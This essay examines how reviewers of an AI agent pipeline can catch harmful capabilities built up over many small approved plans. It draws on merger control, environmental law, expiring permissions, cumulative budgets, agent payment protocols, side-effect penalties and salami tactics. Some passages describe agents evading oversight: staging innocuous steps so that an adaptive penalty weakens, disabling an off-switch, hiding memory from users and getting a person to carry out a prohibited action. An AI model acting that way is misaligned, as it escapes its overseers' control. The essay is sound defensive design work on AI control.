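Tax courts developed these tests to find out what a taxpayer was really doing. A reviewer of plans also needs to know what the plans make possible together, and purpose matters much less to that question. Tax lawyers also consider the time between steps, according to the law firm Wood LLP. If a long gap counts as evidence that steps are separate, a planner who waits longer between steps has an advantage.

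### Counting deals by calendar and by pattern

European merger control relies more on timing than on purpose to link steps. The European Commission reviews a merger if the companies' turnover exceeds certain thresholds, so a buyer might try to stay below them by buying a business in parts. To prevent this, Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation of 2004 treats two or more such purchases between the same parties within two years as a single deal, dated to the last purchase.

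One of the thresholds requires at least two of the companies to each have an EU turnover of more than €250 million. Suppose a very large buyer acquires four divisions from the same seller over eighteen months, each with a turnover of €80 million. The first three fall short at €240 million. The fourth brings the total to €320 million, and the buyer must then notify all four acquisitions, including the three it has already completed, even without proof that it planned the sequence.

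A similar rule for the pipeline might treat all plans that concern the same account within two years as one plan. In every row of the table, it would combine the four approvals at the mail-order company if they fell within that period. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since a fourth purchase after 25 months may be just as closely connected as one after 23. The rule also applies only to deals between the same parties. A company that buys forty small competitors from forty different owners might end up with the whole market without ever triggering the rule.

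US regulators addressed that case in the 2023 Merger Guidelines, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain how they assess mergers. Under the eighth guideline, when a merger is part of a series of acquisitions, the agencies may examine the whole series. They look at the firm's past acquisitions, including attempted ones, and at documents that reveal its strategy, and they may judge each purchase by the cumulative effect of the series. The acquisitions don't have to fall within a fixed period or involve the same seller.

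The guidelines do not bind courts. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff that the guidelines remained in effect. The FTC had already used the idea in a 2023 lawsuit against U.S. Anesthesia Partners over its purchases of more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas. In May 2024, a federal judge allowed the case against the company to proceed but dismissed the claims against the private equity firm that had helped create it.

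Looking for a pattern works well for additive build-up, such as the ten plans that each let the nightly job read one more record system. It works less well for the four approvals, because an account, a copy, a job and a permission don't resemble one another.

### Projects split below a threshold

Environmental law has had to deal with both the deliberate splitting of projects and the mere accumulation of small ones. A 1985 EU directive required an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland set thresholds based on size alone for several types of project: 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation. The European Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled in its favour on this point in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (Case C-392/96, 1999).

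The evidence included a survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare with rare plants and ancient field systems. The survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over 4 hectares each. Farmers had bulldozed limestone pavement and destroyed archaeological remains without any impact assessment. Ireland replied that the area was small compared with the Burren's roughly 30,000 hectares, and that nobody had proved any actual abuse of the thresholds.

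The European Court of Justice did not require such proof. A state that set a threshold by size also had to make sure that developers could not get round the directive by splitting projects, and Ireland had not done so. For the court, it was enough that the wording of the rules allowed splitting. The directive was meant to prevent damage, so waiting for damage to occur would have defeated its purpose.

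Ireland had tried a time window for forests, requiring applicants to include any adjacent land planted by or for them in the previous three years. But different developers could still plant side by side, each staying below 70 hectares, and in theory cover an entire area proposed for protection. Reviewers at the mail-order company would make the same mistake if they added up only one team's requests. They would do better to add up everything that affects the same account.

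The court rejected the part of the complaint about sheep farming. It accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but the Commission had not shown that keeping sheep as Irish farmers did was a "project". Similarly, if a pipeline's nightly job gradually reads more data under a permission it already has, there is no new plan to link to the old ones.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before major actions, but it doesn't tell them what to decide. In the Supreme Court case *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups demanded a single statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which includes parts of four states. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* recounts their theory that agencies must plan comprehensively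 wherever separate activities might have cumulative effects or unintentionally close off alternatives. Closing off alternatives in this way is very close to binding build-up.

The Supreme Court held that the law required no statement on the region without a proposal for the region. The government had studied the area as a whole but had proposed only local projects and a national leasing policy. The justices agreed that an agency may have to review several proposals together if they are pending at the same time and their effects accumulate, but they left it largely to the agency to decide which proposals those were. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in part, warned that courts would now be unable to step in until it was too late for an adequate remedy.

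Open-agency plans would rarely meet the condition that proposals be pending at the same time, because the plans come up one after another. By the time reviewers see the second, someone has usually carried out the first.

### The railway and the oil wells

The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) gave opponents of combined review a strong precedent. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway from Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. A lower court threw out the Board's approval anyway, mainly because the Board had not fully examined the additional oil drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast.

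All eight participating justices voted to reverse that decision, five of them in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh. An agency has to study the effects of the project in front of it, including those that appear later or farther away, such as polluted run-off in a distant river, but it need not study separate projects that may follow, even if it can foresee them. According to Duquesne Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered*, indirect and cumulative effects still count, but courts now tie them more closely to the agency's own action and authority.

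Kavanaugh's reasons apply to AI pipelines with little change. One is that combined review has no natural end. A new airport may someday lead to a new stretch of highway, and a pipeline may lead to a power plant. If an agency had to examine everything that would not have happened without its project, it could never finish. Similarly, almost any later plan at the mail-order company might use the cloud account.

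Kavanaugh also objected to the delay. The Board approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had still not begun when the Court ruled in May 2025. He argued that fear of lawsuits leads agencies to write ever longer environmental impact statements, and that some projects never start. Driggs, Thomas and Granier, in *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, cite an Alaskan gold mine that began production 17 years late because of reviews and litigation. Two of the three represented a mining association in the railway case, so they are not neutral. The ruling may not bring much relief. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, expects it to shift the risk of litigation more than remove it.

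The third objection is about fairness. The Board does not license oil wells or refineries, and a railway must carry whatever its customers reasonably ask it to. Kavanaugh saw no reason to hold the Board responsible for the choices of oil companies that other agencies regulate. The team that asks in cycle 4 to email a weekly list of late parcels could likewise complain that reviewers refused because of a language model another team installed months earlier.

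### Looking back at what is already there

The three justices who agreed only with the outcome, led by Sonia Sotomayor, based their reasoning on the Board's authority. The Board had no legal power to reject the railway because of what others would do with the oil, so further study could not have changed its decision. By the same reasoning, an agency with more power to prevent an effect has more of a duty to consider it. This supports combined review in an open agency, where the same reviewers can refuse or change the account, the copy, the job and the permission. Kavanaugh also allowed that interrelated projects close in time and place might count as one, such as a ski resort and housing built next door at the same time.

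Much of the ruling concerns how authority is divided between courts and agencies. Kavanaugh distinguished between what an agency should do as good policy and what a court may order it to do. That conflict doesn't arise when a company wants its own reviewers to look at more than one plan at a time.

If every agency studies only what it licenses, as the narrow approach also allows, none has to assess the combined effects of the railway, the wells and the refineries. The Board estimated that the additional oil could cause up to 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, roughly as much as Sweden emits. Kavanaugh could answer that other agencies would review the wells when someone proposed them, but that would still be per-cycle review, divided among several agencies.

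The best reply to the worry about endless review is that reviewers can look back at earlier steps instead of predicting later ones. In the railway case, the lower court wanted the Board to predict wells that nobody had yet planned, whereas the nightly job in cycle 4 is already running. The reviewers can list what exists, add the new permission and check what the combination can do. Even in *Kleppe*, the Court noted that an agency could approve one mine and then count its effects when it reviewed the remaining proposals together.

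Reviewing earlier steps would not have stopped the weekly feed to the parcel carrier, because there were no related steps to review at that point. When a commitment is hard to undo, reviewers still need some foresight, or at least a statement from the planner of the further requests it expects to make. If the planner later requested something it had left out, it would have to explain the omission.

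Reviewers also need a limit on how many earlier plans they examine. If a pipeline produces 100 plans and reviewers compare each new plan with every earlier one, they make 4,950 comparisons. They could instead link two plans only if the later one uses, changes or widens access to something the earlier one left behind. If each plan has at most five such predecessors, they make at most 500 comparisons. At the mail-order company, this rule links all four approvals, since the copy and the job are both in the account that receives the permission, but it leaves out a plan to redesign the parcel labels.

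Combined review can also be fairer to the last team than Kavanaugh's objection suggests, because the reviewers don't have to refuse the last request. They can restrict the permission to the carrier's list, or move the nightly job to an account that cannot send anything. The second option shifts the work to an earlier project, which may be where the easiest change is, but which reviewers would not reconsider under per-cycle review.

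This limit works only if the company keeps unrelated work apart. If every team uses the same account and database, every plan touches what every other plan left behind, and the reviewers must again make 4,950 comparisons.

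## The case for limiting totals and letting permissions expire

Under the third proposal, the mail-order company would limit totals and give every permission an end date, so its reviewers wouldn't have to make those 4,950 comparisons. If a pipeline can never hold much money, data or access at one time, reviewers don't need to work out what each plan is for, and a planner with a hidden purpose has few resources to use. Software can enforce both limits by counting, and the count is the same whether or not anyone planned the build-up.

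### Permissions that end by themselves

The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, is that each program should get only the access its current task needs. The permission from cycle 4 broke this rule because it covered every file in the account, not just the carrier's list.

But least privilege applies to each grant separately, so a series of minimal grants can still add up to broad access. The ten plans that each opened one more record system to the nightly job might all have satisfied the principle. Engineers therefore also limit how long access lasts. An expiring permission, often called a lease, lapses after a set time unless someone renews it. The holder may carry a token, a short piece of data that proves it has access, and other systems refuse the token after its expiry time. Claude Code's approval to edit files similarly lapses when the session ends. Without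 an expiry time, someone has to remember that the permission exists and withdraw it by hand.

Suppose reviewers grant one permission per cycle and each lasts L cycles, including the cycle in which it starts. The live permissions then all come from the last L cycles, so at most L of them coexist. If a misuse needs A, B, C and D together, the length of the lease decides whether it is possible:

| Cycle | Granted | Live if L = 2 | Live if L = 4 |
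|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | C | B, C | A, B, C |
| 4 | D | C, D | A, B, C, D |

When L is 2, nobody can assemble the set, whatever the order of the permissions. This is an advantage against complementary build-up, because reviewers don't have to know which combinations are dangerous. But it assumes that reviewers grant only one permission per cycle. If they grant two, all four are live by the second cycle. In general, r permissions per cycle allow up to r × L at once, and the company has to keep that number below the size of the smallest dangerous set, a size it may not know. Renewals cause the same problem. If someone renews A and B once each, all four are live in cycle 4.

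A whole agent can have an expiry time too. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested making agents "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes them. They were concerned about accidents caused by agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended.

### Budgets that reset and budgets that don't

A cumulative budget limits the total used over many cycles and does not reset when a new cycle begins. If the mail-order company lets its pipeline spend 500 per cycle, the pipeline can spend 6,000 over twelve cycles without breaking the rule. With a cumulative budget of 3,000, it could spend 500 per cycle for six cycles and then have to stop, or spend 250 per cycle for all twelve. The company can use both limits, so that the per-cycle limit restricts how much any single bad plan can spend and the cumulative budget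 restricts the total across the series.

A cumulative budget also helps the reviewer who approved access to ten record systems one at a time. A counter capped at eight would block the ninth plan, whatever baseline she used.

If the company grants another 3,000 whenever the first 3,000 runs out, the budget still resets, just over a longer period. When the money runs out, somebody has an occasion to review the whole series, but they may not review it carefully. The company would also need a separate limit on what the pipeline holds, because a spending limit doesn't cover a server that cost 400 in cycle 1 and may still be running in cycle 12.

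### Limits on what agents can pay

Designers of payment systems for AI agents have written such limits into technical specifications. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, standardization will continue in two working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its sign-in standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows an agent to buy things while the user is away. The user first approves an open mandate, a signed set of conditions for the purchase. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that particular payment, and the companies handling the payment check it against the user's conditions. The protocol requires deterministic code for these checks, so a language model cannot get past them with a persuasive argument.

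With the conditions defined in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user could set these limits together:

- at most $500 per payment
- one payment a month, and no more than twelve
- a budget of $3,000 in total
- an expiry date.

Before each payment, the checker adds the requested amount to everything already spent under the mandate. The seventh payment of $500 would bring the total to $3,500, so the checker rejects it, even though it is within the monthly and per-payment limits.

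All of these conditions are optional. Without the budget, the same mandate allows $6,000, and if the user also leaves out the number of payments and the expiry date, there is no limit on the total. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandate in the specification lasts one hour. An hour suits a single purchase, but an agent that pays a monthly bill needs a mandate lasting many months, so the budget has to be the main limit on its total spending.

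A budget is also harder to enforce than a maximum per payment, because the checker has to keep a record of earlier payments. Farigate, a small vendor whose software checks payments by agents, records the budget and the number of payments but does not yet enforce either. Under AP2, the shopping agent is not supposed to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases with the same mandate. But AP2 also treats any AI agent as a potential attacker, so a careful payment company would keep its own count. AP2 defines the maximum per payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so two programmers could set limits that differ by a factor of 100.

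OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* is stricter about individual purchases. Each payment token works only once and must specify a merchant, a checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The payment processor Adyen documents the same required fields for its version. A leftover token is of little use to a later plan, but the tokens do not limit how many more can be issued. Twelve tokens for $500 each add up to $6,000, so whoever issues them has to enforce the cumulative budget.

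The payments company Dakota lets customers cap an agent's spending within a time window, either for each payee or for the agent as a whole. A cap of $500 per payee allows an agent to spend $6,000 in one window by paying twelve payees, and Dakota warns developers in its documentation not to rely on per-payee caps alone. Scheduled payments count toward the caps before any money is sent. If a customer changes the rule about whom the agent may pay, Dakota carries over what the agent has already spent in that window. Both details would hinder a planner trying to get more out of the same budget, but the caps still reset with each new window.

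### Dividing a limit among sub-agents

An agent often hands parts of its work to other agents. If an agent with a budget of 3,000 starts three sub-agents and gives each a copy of its limits, the four of them can spend 12,000 in total.

Permissions are easier to pass on than budgets. If three sub-agents inherit permission to read one file, they can still read only that file. A safe rule is that a sub-agent never gets a permission that its parent lacks or that lasts longer than the parent's own. A budget, however, has to be divided or shared. If the parent has already spent 1,200, it could give each sub-agent 600 of the remaining 1,800, but then the others can't use whatever one sub-agent doesn't need.

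A single shared counter avoids setting aside budget that goes unused, but it has to handle requests one at a time. If the family has spent 2,800 and two sub-agents each request 150 at the same moment, each request looks acceptable because it would bring the total to 2,950, but approving both would bring it to 3,100, which is over the limit.

Under AP2, one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but the current specification does not cover this, so developers have to write their own rules. Those rules need to cover all the agents linked by delegation as a group, since a dangerous combination of permissions can be split among them.

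### Where to start counting

Unlike spending, access and influence have no obvious zero point, so a reviewer who wants to limit them must first choose a baseline. Researchers explored this choice in 2018 and 2019 while trying to stop reinforcement-learning agents from causing damage that their reward functions did not penalize.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

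reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much the difference matters. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When he eats it, the world changes irreversibly, and the agent is penalized for something it didn't do. With this baseline and either of the two more refined measures of distance, the agent took the sushi off the belt before he could eat it.

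The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats his sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that will otherwise drop and break it. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so the agent may keep incurring a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. In many versions of the test, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the experimenters call offsetting.

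*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this stepwise baseline when they revised their paper, and it prevented the interference with the sushi and the offsetting. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes the change, and has no reason to reverse it afterwards.

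But the stepwise baseline already contains everything the agent did in earlier steps. In the example with ten record systems, this is what a reviewer would see at the ninth plan:

| Baseline | Measured change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 9, plus whatever other people have changed | Blames the pipeline for other people's changes |
| Inaction from the start | 9 | May reward undoing something useful |
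| Inaction for this step only | 1 | Forgives the first eight steps |

When an agent is trained with the stepwise penalty, its first eight steps are penalized but don't increase the penalty for the ninth. If the benefit of each step exceeds its penalty, the agent will take all ten steps. A reviewer could turn the penalty into a cumulative budget by measuring each step the same way and storing the running total.

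The inaction baseline may work better for permissions than the vase example suggests. A pipeline that was penalized for every extra permission it held would have an incentive to give some back, which is what the company wants. Offsetting is harmful when people rely on what the pipeline withdraws, as with the customers who were promised instant answers from the carrier.

The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what happens next if the agent does nothing more, once with the action and once without it. This would reveal a nightly job, which runs by itself, but not a preparatory action such as opening an account, because nothing happens there until a later plan uses it.

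Turner and colleagues come closer to capturing preparation because they measure what the agent could do. They use a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals someone might have given the agent, and calculate:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the discounted total of reward i that the agent could collect by pursuing it as well as possible from then on. These rewards need not resemble the designers' real goals. In one test, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

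The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. The basic form of relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts only how much harder other states become to reach. Opening an account makes no state harder to reach, so it would incur no penalty. Turner and colleagues counted gains for a different reason. An agent that escapes a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the escape.

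Even this measure can underestimate preparation when the agent could just as well prepare later. In one example, the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within the first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at step 1 incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing at step 1 can still disable it at step 2. If the penalty were measured against an actual shutdown instead, it would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor γ = 0.996 used in the experiments. The version of the agent that did not simulate ahead failed this test.

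These early results come from worlds of a few squares, and Krakovna and colleagues noted that nobody could compute their exact measure in anything much more complex. Turner returned to the method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted it to language-model agents, replacing Q-values, which are impractical to calculate there, with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The more an action's scores differ from those of a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, the larger its penalty.

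The older method offered no principled way to choose the weight of the penalty, λ. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every action:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The long-run average loss provably stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately misaligned, and the violation rates were close to the targets.

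This guarantee limits a rate, so the total loss can grow for as long as the agent runs. If α is 0.05 and every violation counts as a loss of 1, the target allows about 50 violations in 1,000 actions and 500 in 10,000. The method also adjusts λ using only observed losses. While a staged sequence still looks harmless, each step has a loss of 0 and lowers λ by η × 0.05, so the penalty is weakest when the last step arrives. Nineteen such steps cancel the increase from one full loss.

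### A cumulative budget with a proof

Differential privacy is a method for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The system adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. A system M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible answers:

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

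At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one customer's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

If an analyst asks 100 such questions, the factors multiply and the values of ε add up to 100 × 0.1 = 10. This holds even if she chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The total can be lower if the system accepts a very small extra probability, δ′, that the guarantee fails. Individual losses partly cancel out, and the advanced composition theorem uses this to give, for k questions:

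total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two parts are about 5.26 and 1.05, so the total is about 6.3, compared with 10 under simple addition. Both totals are poor protection, since even e^6.3 is more than 500. For only ten questions, the formula gives about 1.8, and simple addition gives a better total of 1. A company using simple addition with a limit of 1 would therefore have to refuse the eleventh question.

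The limit works without anyone having to judge the purpose of a question. A hundred answers that are useless separately can't reveal more together than the total allows, whatever the analyst does with them afterwards. A reviewer would like the same protection against complementary build-up in general, but it depends on measuring how much each answer reveals in the same unit, and on a proof that these amounts limit what any combination can reveal. No such unit exists for an account, a nightly job and a permission to send files.

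The proof also applies only to answers that come through the protected system. A program that reads the copy of the customer database from cycle 2 gets the original records and uses none of the budget. If two teams run separate protected systems on the same customers, each with a budget of 10, the customers' total exposure can reach 20.

### What the limits miss

A program can keep copies of data after its permission to access the database expires. At the mail-order company, closing the account would also have deleted the copy stored there, unless it had already been moved. Expiring permissions therefore work better when agents can only query data through an interface than when they can copy files elsewhere.

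Knowledge is even harder to withdraw. Shavit and colleagues considered an agent that stores information on the internet and retrieves it in a later session, although its user assumes that it starts with no memory of earlier ones. They also described an agent that gets around a prohibition by emailing a person and persuading them to carry out the prohibited action. A counter that tracks only the agent's own actions would record this as one harmless email.

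Renewals can become routine. If a company needs 100 permissions and each lasts two cycles, reviewers face an average of 50 renewals per cycle. If each lasts ten cycles, the average falls to ten. Shorter leases give a stronger guarantee only if somebody considers each renewal properly, and they leave less time for each one. Shavit and colleagues similarly feared that approvals in general might turn into a "rubber stamp".

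The company could let unused permissions expire automatically and send reviewers only the ones in use. This would remove many preparatory permissions, which often go unused until a later cycle. A deliberate planner could prevent this by using each permission occasionally, but four teams with ordinary needs would have no reason to.

Even with an end date, a renewal is not easy to refuse when other people depend on the access, as the parcel carrier did. The end date helps more if everyone knows about it from the start. A carrier that has been told the weekly feed will stop in June is less likely to plan all its routes around the feed.

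Money, storage and calls to a service are easy to count, but some resources, such as a carrier's dependence on a data feed, have no natural unit. A company could assign points instead, with 1 for an account and 5 for a copy of the customer database, but this assumes that risks add up, which they don't when the pieces complement each other. A cap low enough to stop every dangerous set of four pieces would also stop four harmless ones.

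Tight caps also prevent useful work. The company that reaches its limit of 3,000 after six cycles may have spent all of it well. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that such restrictions make agents less useful and that operators have to weigh this against the reduction in risk. The problem is greater for the large projects Drexler envisioned, since a budget large enough to build a factory can also pay for many other things. Someone has to judge what a large budget is for, which reintroduces some of the interpretation of purposes that the proposal was meant to avoid.

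Once people know the cap, some will aim just below it, and others will ask for it to be raised. Suppose the company raises the cumulative budget of 3,000 by 10% each time it blocks further spending. After eight increases, the budget is about 6,430, more than the pipeline could have spent in twelve cycles under the limit that reset each cycle.

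## The case for resisting every small advance: salami tactics between states

The fourth proposal is to fix a line in advance and refuse every step across it, even those that seem too small to argue about. A spending cap, for example, doesn't limit spending if the company raises it by 10% whenever it gets in the way. Military strategists have worked on this approach for decades because states can lose territory and influence to rivals who take a little at a time.

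Strategists use the term salami tactics for a rival's repeated use of small faits accomplis to gain what it could not take all at once. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which the other side must then accept or work to reverse. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass traces the term to the late 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party. Rákosi compared this to cutting slices off a salami.

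### Why nobody fights over one slice

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed salami tactics in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). He imagines a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, wades around and goes slightly deeper. Soon the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight, though each step was little worse than the one they had just allowed.

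States have the same difficulty because they can't define a commitment in every detail. A government that has promised to defend a border won't start a war when a few drunken soldiers wander across it. Some violations are too small to trigger the promise, and usually nobody knows exactly where the limit is. A rival can test it at little risk by stopping a convoy or flying over the border. If the other side objects, the rival calls it an accident. Otherwise, it repeats the act on a larger scale and later claims a right to do so.

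Suppose a territory is worth v to its defender, a rival takes it in n equal slices, and resisting any one slice costs c. Salami tactics can work when:

v/n < c < v

With v = 100, n = 20 and c = 12, the defender would accept a loss of 12 to save the whole territory, but not to save one slice worth 5. The rival knows this. If the defender decides about each slice separately, it gives up all twenty and loses 100.

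Resisting the first slice is worthwhile if it is likely enough to end the whole series. Even a 13% chance justifies it, since 0.13 × 100 = 13, which is more than 12. Resistance becomes less worthwhile the longer the defender waits. After eighteen slices, only 10 is left to save, so the defender would do better to let it go even if resistance were certain to work.

The case for resisting is much weaker if each act of resistance saves only the slice in dispute. Nobody would lose 12 to save the last slice, which is worth 5. Both sides know this, so resisting over the slice before it also saves only 5, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier slice. A promise to resist every time could then mean losing 20 × 12 = 240 to protect something worth 100. The promise is still worthwhile if the rival gives up after no more than eight attempts, for a loss of 96, and nothing is lost if the rival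 believes it and never tries. But the rival can work this out too. Schelling thought it would be hard to stop the Soviets from expecting what his children called "one more chance".

A fait accompli makes the promise even less believable, because the defender then has to start the fight. Schelling compares this to a legal doctrine that blames an accident on whoever had the last clear chance to prevent it. When both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges things to its liking and leaves the other with the last chance to stop. He repeats a story in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it wasn't worth a war to him either, Khrushchev agreed, but said the West would be the one that had to cross a frontier.

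### When each slice makes the next one easier to take

Losing a slice may also weaken the defender, which the argument so far has left out. A port or a ridge, for example, may help whoever holds it win the next war. In the 1990s, game theorists modelled bargaining over things that change the two sides' later bargaining power.

A simplified version shows the main result. Two states each hold 50 of 100 units of territory. If they fight, the winner takes everything, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and the war costs the defender 10. The defender can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so it accepts any demand that leaves it at least 40. The rival's share rises to 60. What happens next depends on how much the extra territory improves the rival's chance of winning:

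| Each unit gained improves the rival's chance by | Rival's share after successive demands |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 60, 65, 67.5 and so on, approaching 70 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 60, 75, 97.5, then everything |

In the first row, the concessions lead to a stable division. In the second, four demands eliminate the defender, even though accepting each one was better than fighting. The simplified defender compares each demand only with an immediate war, but the full models, in which states look ahead, produce the same two outcomes. These models assume that states can transfer territory in small amounts. If the rival demands something that can't be divided, such as a fortress that would decide the next war, the defender may have good reason to fight at once. Maass cites later work showing that such bargaining can also end in war if the two sides value the future differently.

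A defender deciding whether to resist therefore needs to know both what a slice is worth and what it would let the rival do next. A small slice that shifts the odds a lot may deserve more resistance than a large one that doesn't.

### When salami tactics pay

In Maass's definition, salami tactics take place within a lasting rivalry, each step is small enough that the aggressor doesn't expect major retaliation, and there is a prospect of further steps. The aggressor doesn't have to succeed more than once or plan the whole series in advance.

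His model has two moves. One state decides whether to carry out a fait accompli, and its rival then accepts the change or retaliates, by military or other means. In words, his two main inequalities are:

- **The rival accepts if:** cost of retaliating > chance of reversing the change × (loss now + later losses it fears).
- **The state acts if:** chance of keeping the gains × (gain now + later gains it expects) > cost of acting + expected punishment.

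Suppose again that the rival loses 5 from a slice and 12 from retaliating. If retaliation has a 60% chance of reversing the change, the rival should retaliate once it fears losing more than 15 later, since 0.6 × (5 + 15) = 12. If the chance is only 20%, it should retaliate only when it fears losing more than 55. An aggressor that quickly makes a change hard to undo can therefore take much more before the rival has reason to retaliate.

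Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, reversal is unlikely, the aggressor loses little by carrying out the fait accompli, the rival has little fear of further losses, and the aggressor expects further gains. The last two are hard to keep up together, because the aggressor has to persuade its rival that it won't take more, and each new gain makes that less convincing.

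A state may also act when it expects retaliation. Suppose both sides believe that 100 is at stake in the long run and the chance of reversal is 20%. The rival retaliates, because 0.2 × 100 = 20 is more than 12. But the aggressor still expects to keep 80, so it goes ahead if it would lose less than 80 from the action and the punishment together.

### Florida and Crimea

Maass's first case is the American annexation of Florida, then a Spanish possession. In 1810, President James Madison sent an agent to West Florida to encourage a revolt. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison announced the annexation of the surrounding district a month later. The Spanish garrison at Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In East Florida, another American agent gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized a border town. When Britain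 protested, Madison disavowed the agent but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back.

In 1818, General Andrew Jackson entered Florida to fight the Seminoles and seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. President James Monroe claimed that Jackson had exceeded his orders, while Secretary of State John Quincy Adams used the captures to pressure Spain, warning its negotiator that unless Spain agreed soon, it would have no Florida left to give. Spain agreed to cede the territory in 1819.

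All five of Maass's conditions were present. Spain's American empire was falling apart, and the European powers had agreed not to give it military aid, so Spain risked losing far more than Florida in a war over a few forts. The United States had spent very little, relying mostly on local rebels, individual agents and frontier militias. It also reassured Spain by accepting a firm boundary with Spanish Mexico and giving up its claim to Texas, although six years later Adams was asking independent Mexico to move that boundary.

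The second case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. In 2008, Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war. In February 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized the parliament, airports and military bases of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula. President Vladimir Putin said they were local self-defence groups and admitted only later that Russian troops were involved. The United States ruled out a military response both times.

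Maass treats Crimea as an example of a state acting despite likely retaliation, because Putin probably expected economic and diplomatic punishment in 2014. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister estimated the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion. But Russia had secured its naval base at Sevastopol and halted Ukraine's progress towards joining NATO, and sanctions were unlikely to reverse either gain.

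In 2022, after Maass's article appeared, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion supported earlier fears that further losses would follow Crimea, though it doesn't prove that a firmer response in 2014 would have prevented the war.

Maass chose both cases because they fit his model closely, and he leaves it to later studies to look at states that could have used salami tactics but didn't. The cases show how his conditions can work together, but not how well they predict what states will do.

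### How often states take land this way

Maass reports that the political scientist Dan Altman, using data he collected, found that states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat since the First World War.

In the interview *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, US Army officer Colas (2022) describes Altman's faits accomplis as limited uses of military force in which a state seizes limited, disputed territory and hopes to avoid war. Altman found 65 of them after 1945, but only four cases in which a state used force to try to absorb another state completely, and even fewer attempts to do so by threats alone. Crimea counts as a limited seizure, although Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy. Ukraine suffered only one casualty.

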